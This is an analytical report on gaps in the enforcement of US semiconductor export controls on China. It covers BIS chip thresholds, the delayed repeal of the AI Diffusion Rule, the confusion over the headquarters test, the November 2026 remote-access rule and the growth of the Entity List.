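# Gaps in the enforcement of semiconductor export controls

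## What the controls restrict and who enforces them

US export controls on semiconductors limit who outside the United States may receive advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, and related software and know-how. Their main target is China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the controls into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act also exempts the agency from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. BIS therefore issues many chip rules as "interim final rules", which take effect before it collects comments.

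An export licence is permission from BIS to sell particular goods to a particular customer for a particular use. Most American exports do not need one. Where the EAR require a licence, the requirement still applies to the goods after they leave the United States, so a later shipment from Malaysia to China, or a transfer between two companies inside Malaysia, can need its own licence.

BIS can approve exports that require a licence, so how much the requirement restricts them depends on its policy for reviewing applications. A "presumption of denial" means BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, while "case-by-case review" means it can decide either way. Most applications to send advanced AI chips to China face a presumption of denial, though since January 2026 BIS has reviewed Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case. BIS has wide discretion even over exports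 to blacklisted companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, updated on 2 December 2026, describes how BIS blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei in 2019 and began to allow licences for 4G mobile technology a year later.

### Item, recipient and end use

A sale can need a licence because of what the seller is shipping, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it.

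Controls on items are based on the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of sensitive product a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The enforcement debate is mainly about these AI chips. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination.

Controls on recipients mostly apply to named parties. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's public list of foreign parties that may not receive specified items without a licence, including some items that other buyers in the same country can get without one. An unlisted company is not covered, even if a listed company owns it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to cover companies at least half owned by listed parties, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027.

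End-use controls apply whoever the buyer is. They cover, for instance, work on supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China. Since November 2026, they have also covered data centers abroad that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power over a network. The data center control depends on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans, which makes it harder to enforce than a control on named buyers.

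### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides whether a chip is advanced enough to control mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Datasheets by convention count each such step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers going in. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest counts.

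The H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, is the usual unit of comparison. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, which a datasheet from Nvidia (2024) puts at half as much, or about 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the control threshold of 4,800. Eight-bit arithmetic gives the same TPP because it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

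A limit on TPP alone would miss small, efficient chips that a buyer could wire together in larger numbers. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls under the strictest tier if its density is 5.92 or more, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. A lower tier covers some chips between the limits. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both tiers. The Congressional Research Service sees a possible grey area around Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a powerful workstation card released in September 2026.

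TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic but not how fast it can fetch data from memory, which matters a great deal when a trained AI model is answering users. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down H100 for the Chinese market, had fewer processing cores but kept fast memory, so it remained useful for that work. BIS also uses TPP to measure whole data centers. The November 2026 control begins at a combined TPP of 12 million (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), equal to about 760 H100s.

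### Chips made abroad and buyers based abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. A chip that went straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen would never cross an American border. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends the EAR to items that foreign factories make with certain US technology, software or equipment.

Suppose a Chinese chip designer is on the Entity List, its listing carries this rule, and it sends a design to TSMC. TSMC's factory uses American tools, so the finished chip is subject to the EAR even though no American company designed or made it, and TSMC needs a licence from BIS to send the chip to the designer. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020. In October 2023 it applied the rule to two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and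 Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports.

The controls' weak point is their reliance on the manufacturer knowing whose chip it is making. Huawei got TSMC to produce its Ascend AI chips by placing the orders through other design firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do this, for example, with an attestation from a BIS-approved designer or, in some cases, by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

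A second rule deals with Chinese companies that buy abroad. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply controlled AI chips to any company, wherever it is located, if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China). A seller therefore needs a licence to supply the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, but before November 2026 it generally didn't need one to supply the same chips to a locally owned Singapore firm.

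Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework of January 2025, had moved this headquarters test to a different part of the regulations. When BIS then declined to enforce that framework, exporters asked whether the test still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, in guidance that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes as closing an ambiguity. BIS still presumes denial for these sales. It will therefore review a license application for an H200 case by case if the chip is going to a Chinese company's data center in China, but will presume denial if the same chip is going to that company's data center in Malaysia.

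### The main steps since 2022

- October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) brought advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China under licence, taking effect in stages from 7 October.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip thresholds. The new ones caught the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had built for China by slowing the links between chips.
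- December 2024: BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, restricted high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips use) and added 140 names to the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule and, a day later, the new duties for chip factories.
- April 2025: BIS required a licence for the H20.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
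- August 2025: BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15 percent of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- September 2025: BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, then suspended it in November as part of a trade truce with China.
- January 2026: BIS moved H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: BIS confirmed the headquarters test.
- November 2026: BIS restricted remote access through foreign data centers, added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

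The same administration tightened and loosened the rules within months, so anyone assessing whether "the controls" work has to specify which version.

### What the controls are for

Officials have given several purposes for the controls, and a control can achieve one while failing at another. According to the Congressional Research Service, the stated aims since 2018 have been to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, limit its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them, and maintain the American lead. The emphasis has changed with each rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives priority to military and intelligence uses, namely weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users, because BIS judges that they do not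 pose the same threat. The January 2026 rule is meant to keep the United States technologically ahead, which BIS considers compatible with selling China good chips that are not the best.

These aims need different tests. A few thousand smuggled chips could be enough for a weapons laboratory but make little difference to the total computing power of Chinese AI companies. If the purpose is to slow those companies down, the relevant comparison is with what they would have had without the controls, which no one can observe directly. The statements of purpose also don't specify how large a lead, or how long a delay, would count as success. Much of the disagreement over whether the controls work arises because critics and defenders hold them to different standards.

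### Who does what

BIS writes the rules, decides on licences together with other agencies, investigates violations and imposes civil penalties. An interagency committee decides on additions to the Entity List. BIS does not always draft the rules itself. In an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation, BIS (2026) described the text of the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

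The Justice Department handles criminal cases, and it can decline to prosecute a company that BIS penalizes. In June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German company Bosch for sensors and software that its German subsidiaries had supplied to Huawei. The items came under US law only through a foreign direct product rule. The Justice Department declined to pursue charges, citing Bosch's voluntary disclosure and cooperation, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

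Sellers do most of the daily checking. An exporter has to classify its product, screen the customer against the lists and follow up "red flags" that suggest a false buyer or a hidden destination. It is liable for what it knew or had reason to know. The Congressional Research Service notes that this standard and the scarcity of information about Chinese companies may together limit how much a seller has to investigate. The seller responsible for the first check also earns money from the sale, and many chips pass through server makers and resellers before they reach a user.

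Once a shipment is abroad, American officials depend on other governments. Singapore and Malaysia control their own ports, and BIS has had trouble inspecting even licensed users inside China. Two allies, Japan and the Netherlands, also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, but unlike the United States, they generally do not require another licence when a buyer re-exports a controlled item to a third country.

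### Three kinds of gap

"Enforcement gap" is a loose phrase, and it covers at least three different failures.

Sometimes no binding rule forbids a transaction. Nvidia could lawfully sell the A800 and H800 before the October 2023 thresholds took effect, and foreign data centers could in many cases lawfully rent restricted chips to Chinese companies before November 2026. Stopping these transactions required new rules rather than more inspectors, and the delay in writing those rules is publicly documented.

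In other cases a rule exists but does not cover the company involved. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and BIS never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers. ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, is also unlisted and can buy American chipmaking equipment. Closing these gaps means adding a company to the list or widening a definition. Outsiders can check the list, but they can't see what evidence BIS had when it left a company off.

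In the remaining kind of failure, someone breaks a rule without being caught. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reportedly identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips, a model that BIS does not allow into China, in the networks of the state-owned carrier China Telecom. Closing this gap takes investigators, inspections and foreign cooperation. This gap is also the hardest to measure, because the known cases include only the violations that somebody detected.

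In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had obtained servers built around Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. He said it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". The allegation could describe any of three situations, which the rules treat differently. If Moonshot or a subsidiary took delivery without a licence, the headquarters test applied and someone broke the law. If Moonshot rented time on the servers from an independent Thai operator, the law at that date did not clearly forbid it, although BIS had warned in May 2025 that a supplier who knew of a prohibited end use could be liable. If the operator was a nominally local company with ties to China, the legality depends on who its ultimate parent was.

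## How long rules took to follow announcements

Whether an overseas deal such as Moonshot's alleged use of servers in Thailand was legal depends on which rules bound the seller that day, and for much of 2025 and 2026 that was hard to say. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule and replace it. The regulation that did so appeared 555 days later, on 19 November 2026. Lags like this are the best-documented part of the enforcement gap, because agencies date their rules and press releases. Measuring them takes care because an export rule can have separate dates for announcement, publication, legal effect and compliance.

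### The AI Diffusion Rule and its long repeal

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies faced almost no limits, while most other countries faced caps on chip purchases, which they could raise by meeting security and reporting standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Licence applications for exports to China and others in the bottom tier faced a presumption of denial. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. Chip and AI executives said the rule would hold back development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as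 Biden Exits*.

The AI Diffusion Rule was legally in effect from the start, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, under the new administration, BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that its head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also said it planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and would issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date for either.

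The Commerce Department then drafted new rules at least twice without issuing them. By 4 July 2025 it had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bloomberg's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025). Officials planned to pair those controls with the formal rescission, according to Malay Mail (2025). If they had done so that summer, the lag would have been a couple of months.

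The other draft went to the White House's regulatory review office on 26 February 2026 under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation". Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes a plan under which foreign countries might have had to invest in American data centers, or give security guarantees, before they could receive 200,000 chips or more. The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The administration had already rejected one worldwide licensing system. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March, after 15 days, without giving a reason. A US official told Freifeld that the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft".

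The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations all this time. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May press release was itself a rule. This matters because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and gives Congress 60 days to overturn it by a special procedure.

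The Commerce Department argued that the press release only opened a rulemaking process and told the public how the department would use its discretion. In its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO treated the release as two acts. It agreed that the planned rescission was not final, since Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. But it found that the order not to enforce was a rule, because the order applied to everyone the regulations covered, had future effect, and ended real duties. Commerce therefore had to submit it to Congress.

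Agencies often relax enforcement without making a new rule, so GAO had to explain how this case differed. One comparison was with a year when the Education Department suspended the usual penalties for missed student-loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money and interest still accrued, so their obligations hadn't changed. Commerce, in contrast, was acting as though the licensing duties no longer existed. GAO also quoted Commerce's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

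The decision had little visible effect on exporters. Warren had it printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, but BIS was still referring to its non-enforcement policy at the end of the month. Lawyers at Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions for compliance", which in effect meant guessing.

### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

The most serious uncertainty concerned the headquarters test of November 2023, which covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS originally put this test in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on end users. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips, which the United States most wanted to keep from China, into section 742.6 as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it did not say whether the older test still applied to those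 chips.

Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (2026) that BIS was widely expected to keep requiring licences for every buyer in the roughly 45 countries under chip restrictions since 2023. Singapore and Malaysia were not among those countries. A server maker with an order from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could read the rules as requiring a licence or as not requiring one.

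The question became public through "The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous memo by people outside the administration, which was dated 29 May 2026 and spread quickly through the government. On Sunday 31 May, 383 days after the announcement that had caused the confusion, BIS posted its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS wrote that it had received questions about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, and that "the answer is yes". It reasoned that the headquarters test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so a policy of not enforcing that rule's new requirements could not have suspended the test.

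Critics think Chinese companies used the opening to buy chips. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who wrote that they "have been buying these chips, very likely at scale". BIS's guidance told genuine data center operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, takes this as a sign that unlicensed sales had happened. That inference is weak, because an agency that didn't know whether such sales had happened might say the same thing to avoid shutting down data centers overnight. FDD also points to a surge in purchase orders from Southeast Asia, but the region was having a data center boom,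 so orders would have risen anyway.

The official position is that no gap existed. A BIS official told Hawkins that anyone who shipped chips to Chinese firms abroad without a licence, even before the guidance, had broken the law. The behaviour of companies and the agency gives this some support. Some firms had kept applying for licences, for instance to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. BIS's H200 rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China, which would have made little sense if those buyers needed no licence.

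Nvidia told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already imposed a licence requirement on it by letter, so it could not have made such shipments in any case. AMD was under similar individual controls. But most AI chips reach customers inside servers that other companies assemble, and the letters to Nvidia and AMD did not determine what those companies could do. Nvidia's spokesperson said its partners had always acted as though there were no loophole.

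Some Trump officials disagreed with BIS, believing that the agency's May 2025 decisions had made the shipments legal until the Sunday notice. The memo also alleged that BIS had confirmed this to one company in a written advisory opinion in spring 2026. It offered no evidence, and the BIS official called the claim false. When Hawkins asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

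BIS has the stronger legal argument about its own intentions, but the year of confusion still did harm. A rule restrains sellers only if they believe it applies to them, and officials in the same administration could not agree on whether this one did. The confusion would also make it harder to punish anyone who had shipped chips in the interval, since a seller could point to the press release. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig saw a risk of "inadvertent violations due to industry-wide confusion". In *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, they read the guidance's reference to voluntary self-disclosure as a possible hint that BIS expected exporters to review their past sales. On 17 June, BIS clarified in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

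The dates don't show how many chips moved during those 383 days. One industry source told Reuters their guess was hundreds of thousands, while Hawkins found it unclear whether any were sold. Counting them would require shipping or customer records, and the wider estimates of diverted chips don't isolate this route.

### The same problem at the chip factories

The memo also described a gap involving the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, under which chip factories must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in classification 3A090.a. But that classification doesn't by itself make a licence necessary. The regulations must also require a licence for that class of chip at that destination, and the AI Diffusion Rule had imposed that requirement for most of the world.

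Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, argued that BIS had therefore left the foundry rule in place but removed its legal basis. If so, TSMC or Samsung might have been free to make advanced chips for a company such as Tencent, a hypothetical example that people familiar with the discussions gave Hawkins. BIS denied this too, saying it had not withdrawn any part of the foundry rule. The 31 May guidance did not address the question, and McGuire complained about the omission at the time. BIS did not settle the question by regulation until November.

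### What BIS required from November 2026

BIS's press release about the new rule is dated 15 November 2026. The agency filed the text the next day, and the rule took effect when it was published on 19 November. The most important part of the rule deals with remote access.

Before then, American export law mostly treated renting computing power as a service that it did not regulate. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014.

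The new control applies to the supply of chips to the data center rather than to the rental contract. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to companies with parents there. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, equal to about 760 H100s or 95 common eight-chip servers. That is modest by current standards but far more than a university laboratory would normally have.

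The count covers a single site or several "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work and data as one system. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to check whether BIS might add them together, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers. Their advice suggests a possible way around the rule. On its face, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centers without any of them reaching the threshold. BIS would then have to show that the sites were linked, which an inspector could not do by counting servers because it depends on how the network is designed.

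The control also applies after chips are delivered. If a data center in Brazil buys chips for local customers and later begins to serve a large Chinese one, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Operators that were already serving such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". For existing services, the first real deadline therefore comes 645 days after the May 2025 announcement.

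BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese shopping or social media company can still rent American chips abroad to run such systems. BIS and data center operators must therefore distinguish this use from others, although the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day.

The control covers data centers anywhere in the world if they serve companies headquartered in arms-embargoed nations, as Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The summary published with Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) wrongly puts the data centers themselves "in arms-embargoed nations". Shipments to data centers in China already needed a licence, so a rule limited to them would have added very little.

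#### Five more countries, and stricter presumptions for factories

Sellers now also need a licence to ship controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The rule covers all customers except companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, which can receive chips without a licence if the seller meets reporting requirements. Stan describes the reports as monthly. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

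BIS narrowed the ways a chip factory can show that an advanced chip is not controlled. Factories could previously do so in three ways, through an approved chip designer, an approved packaging company, or a designer that met set criteria for authorization, according to an April notice (BIS, 2026). The new limits apply to designers that BIS has not approved or authorized, and they depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A factory can no longer clear some of these designers' chips based on its own checks or a packager's, and needs to go to BIS instead.

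BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document, including the control on model weights. It kept a few pieces, such as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. This fits BIS's spring 2025 entry in the government's regulatory agenda, where it said it intended to rescind "portions" of the framework. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reproduces the entry. The press release that spring, however, had announced the rescission of the whole rule.

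#### The argument over earlier deployments

BIS presents the remote access control as "a logical extension of existing controls". It also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of older data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If the earlier arrangements were lawful, an operator that built such a data center before November 2026 only has to meet the February deadline. But if BIS treats some of them as violations, the operator could face penalties for things it did while the agency's published opinions seemed to permit them.

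The opinions of 2009 and 2014 favour the operators, and Wiley states flatly that US export controls did not bar remote access before the rule. But the opinions addressed whether providing computing power is an export, not whether a company may ship chips to a data center when it knows they will serve a prohibited end use. BIS had warned in May 2025 that such shipments could create liability, which gives it an answer to the operators, though perhaps not a complete one. An operator with an ordinary Chinese commercial tenant seems to have a strong defence, but one that knowingly built a cluster for a military customer does not.

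### Slow repairs and quick exceptions

BIS also took more than a year to fix the first chip controls. The October 2023 thresholds, which caught Nvidia's A800 and H800, came into force for exporters generally on 17 November 2023, 406 days after the first rule began to take effect. BIS described the package as closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Unlike the lag in 2025 and 2026, this one did not follow a promise of a new rule by a certain date. BIS had to see how the industry responded to the first thresholds before it knew what to change, but a year gave companies a long time to sell products designed around them.

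Advance warning of a rule can weaken it by giving companies time to stockpile. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024. Reuters had reported that August that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory because they expected the restriction. They had at least four months to do so. BIS then gave companies until 31 December to comply with some of the controls it issued that day, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. Stockpiles bought before a ban are legal, so later enforcement cannot recover them.

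In January 2024 the Commerce Department also tried to address remote access by proposing that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when foreigners used their services to train large AI models. It asked for comments first instead of issuing an interim final rule, and had not finalized the proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later. The proposal would have produced information about who was renting chips, but it would not have forbidden most rentals or covered data centers owned by foreign companies.

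Other decisions took days or weeks:

| Decision | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the AI Diffusion Rule | 13 May 2025: BIS announces it | 19 November 2026: rule published | 555 |
| Require licences for Malaysia and Thailand | 4 July 2025: press reports a draft | 19 November 2026: rule published | 503 |
| Repair the first chip thresholds | 7 October 2022: first controls begin | 17 November 2023: new thresholds in force | 406 |
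| Confirm the headquarters test | 13 May 2025: doubt arises | 31 May 2026: guidance posted | 383 |
| Review H200 sales to China case by case | 10 December 2025: press reports the decision | 15 January 2026: rule published | 36 |
| Suspend the Affiliates Rule | 30 October 2025: Treasury Secretary announces it | 10 November 2025: suspension begins | 11 |

The long intervals in the table are all for measures to tighten or clarify the controls, and the short ones are for measures to loosen them. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the starting points are not strictly comparable, since a leaked draft is a weaker commitment than a presidential decision. Rules that loosen controls are also simpler to write, because they mostly change a review policy or postpone a date, whereas a control on remote access has to define a data center, a customer and a significant amount of computing.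 Still, the H200 case shows that when the president wanted a rule on advanced chips, the government could publish it about five weeks after the decision.

### Why it took 18 months

Legal procedure is the easiest explanation for the delay to dismiss, because BIS can put a rule into effect without waiting for comments. It did this in November 2026 with a rule that was binding on the day of publication, although the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. BIS could have rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule the same way in the summer of 2025 and added one sentence to keep the headquarters test.

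The replacement rule was held up at approval, after Commerce had produced two drafts. Staff losses can slow the drafting of chip rules, which takes specialists, but BIS still wrote the H200 rule and the Affiliates Rule during the same 18 months.

Disagreement inside the government explains more of the delay. Hawkins describes months of wrangling over whether China should be able to buy leading technology at all. The draft rule was withdrawn in March 2026 after going to other agencies for their views. When a rule finally appeared, BIS publicly said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Since BIS disclaimed authorship, it probably wasn't the agency pushing for the rule, although it hasn't explained why it chose those words.

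Trade talks with China are a plausible cause of the delays, and they were clearly decisive for one rule. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule after President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, while China suspended its new restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. ArentFox Schiff point out that the news came first from the Treasury Secretary, in a television interview, and then from the White House, not from BIS. If officials were willing to trade away one export control, they may well have held back others to protect the truce. But the evidence that they did so with the remote access rule is only circumstantial. The Malaysia and Thailand draft had been stalled for more than three months when the leaders met, so the meeting cannot account for the whole delay.

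Objections from companies and allies explain why the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, since BIS cited the burden on business and the harm to diplomatic relations. They are a weaker explanation for why the administration did not replace it, because industry also wanted clarity, and a short rule confirming which of the old requirements still applied would have placed little burden on sellers.

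Embarrassment may have finally moved the government to act. BIS posted its guidance on subsidiaries two days after the date on the anonymous memo. In November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* presented the rule as a possible way for the department to answer its critics. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight. The timing is suggestive, but a rule this detailed must have been in preparation well before its release, so embarrassment can at most have hurried it.

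## How the Entity List grows and whom it misses

Adding a company to the Entity List should be much quicker than writing a rule on remote access, because BIS mostly has to publish a name, an address and a licensing policy. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. But BIS added nobody between 8 October 2025 and 26 June 2026, although the committee that approves listings had reportedly cleared more than 100 companies.

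### From a proposal to a published name

The Entity List began in February 1997 as a way to limit nuclear proliferation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal.

The End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs, decides which names to add to the Entity List. State, Defense and Energy are the other regular members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a name. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. Adding a name requires a majority vote. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a review board and finally to the President.

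The legal test for listing a party is fairly easy to meet. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. When BIS listed Singapore-based Megaspeed in November 2026, it cited a significant risk of diversion without stating that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

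Getting off the list is harder than getting on it. A company can write to the committee's chair to request removal, but removal takes a unanimous vote, so any one agency can block it, and the company can't appeal. Modifying an entry, for instance when a listed company changes its name, also takes a unanimous vote.

After the committee votes to add a company, BIS drafts and publishes the amendment. The vote counts as every agency's consent to publication, so the text skips the usual interagency review. But the procedure sets a deadline only for the vote, so BIS can hold an approved name for a month or a year, and the other agencies have no obvious way to force it to publish. The committee can also choose to inform a party privately by letter, so outsiders who read the list will not see the restriction.

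### What a listing does and does not stop

A listing creates a licence requirement rather than a ban. Applications to supply listed parties generally face a presumption of denial, but "exporters can always apply for a license" (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). The entries BIS added in September 2025 and November 2026 cover all items subject to the EAR, including ordinary American goods such as basic electronic parts.

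The committee also applies the foreign direct product rule to some chip companies. In September 2025 it applied the rule to Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology, which BIS said were involved in producing high-performance chips for uses including AI.

American companies can still buy from a listed company, and a listing doesn't freeze assets as the Treasury's blocking sanctions do. It also doesn't recover goods the company already has. Goods in transit may still get through. For example, BIS let shipments that were on their way on 12 September 2025 continue without a new licence if they arrived by 14 October.

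### Counting the names

Across all countries, the list held roughly 200 companies in its first decade, about 700 in early 2017 and almost 1,400 in late 2020. China accounted for about 715 entities in July 2024, and BIS added 42 more entries under China in September and October 2025.

| Period | Additions | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 82 | Entities, in two sets of revisions |
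| September 2025 | 32 | Entries for 29 organizations; 23 entries are under China |
| October 2025 | 29 | 26 entities and 3 addresses; 19 entries are under China |
| January to June 2026 | 0 | |
| November 2026 | 7 | Companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |

The 2025 figures come from Miller & Chevalier, whose tally starts in March and comes to 143. That total mixes separate organizations with repeat listings and related firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced 32 "entities" in its September rule, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). But it counted the Hong Kong arm of Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics three times, under China, Singapore and Taiwan, and a firm called Smart Mail Services twice, under Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Without these repeats there are 29 organizations. Seven of them belong to or are grouped with Fudan Microelectronics, so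 a reader could reasonably count them as one target.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 29 additions in October, consisting of 26 entities and three addresses (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). BIS lists an address when, for example, a company-registration agent or logistics firm there has handled a lot of diverted goods. One address can represent many companies. An alias is another name for a party already on the list, and BIS doesn't count it as an addition. BIS also corrected 27 existing entries in September, mostly for spelling or punctuation. Including these corrections could inflate a count of changes to the list.

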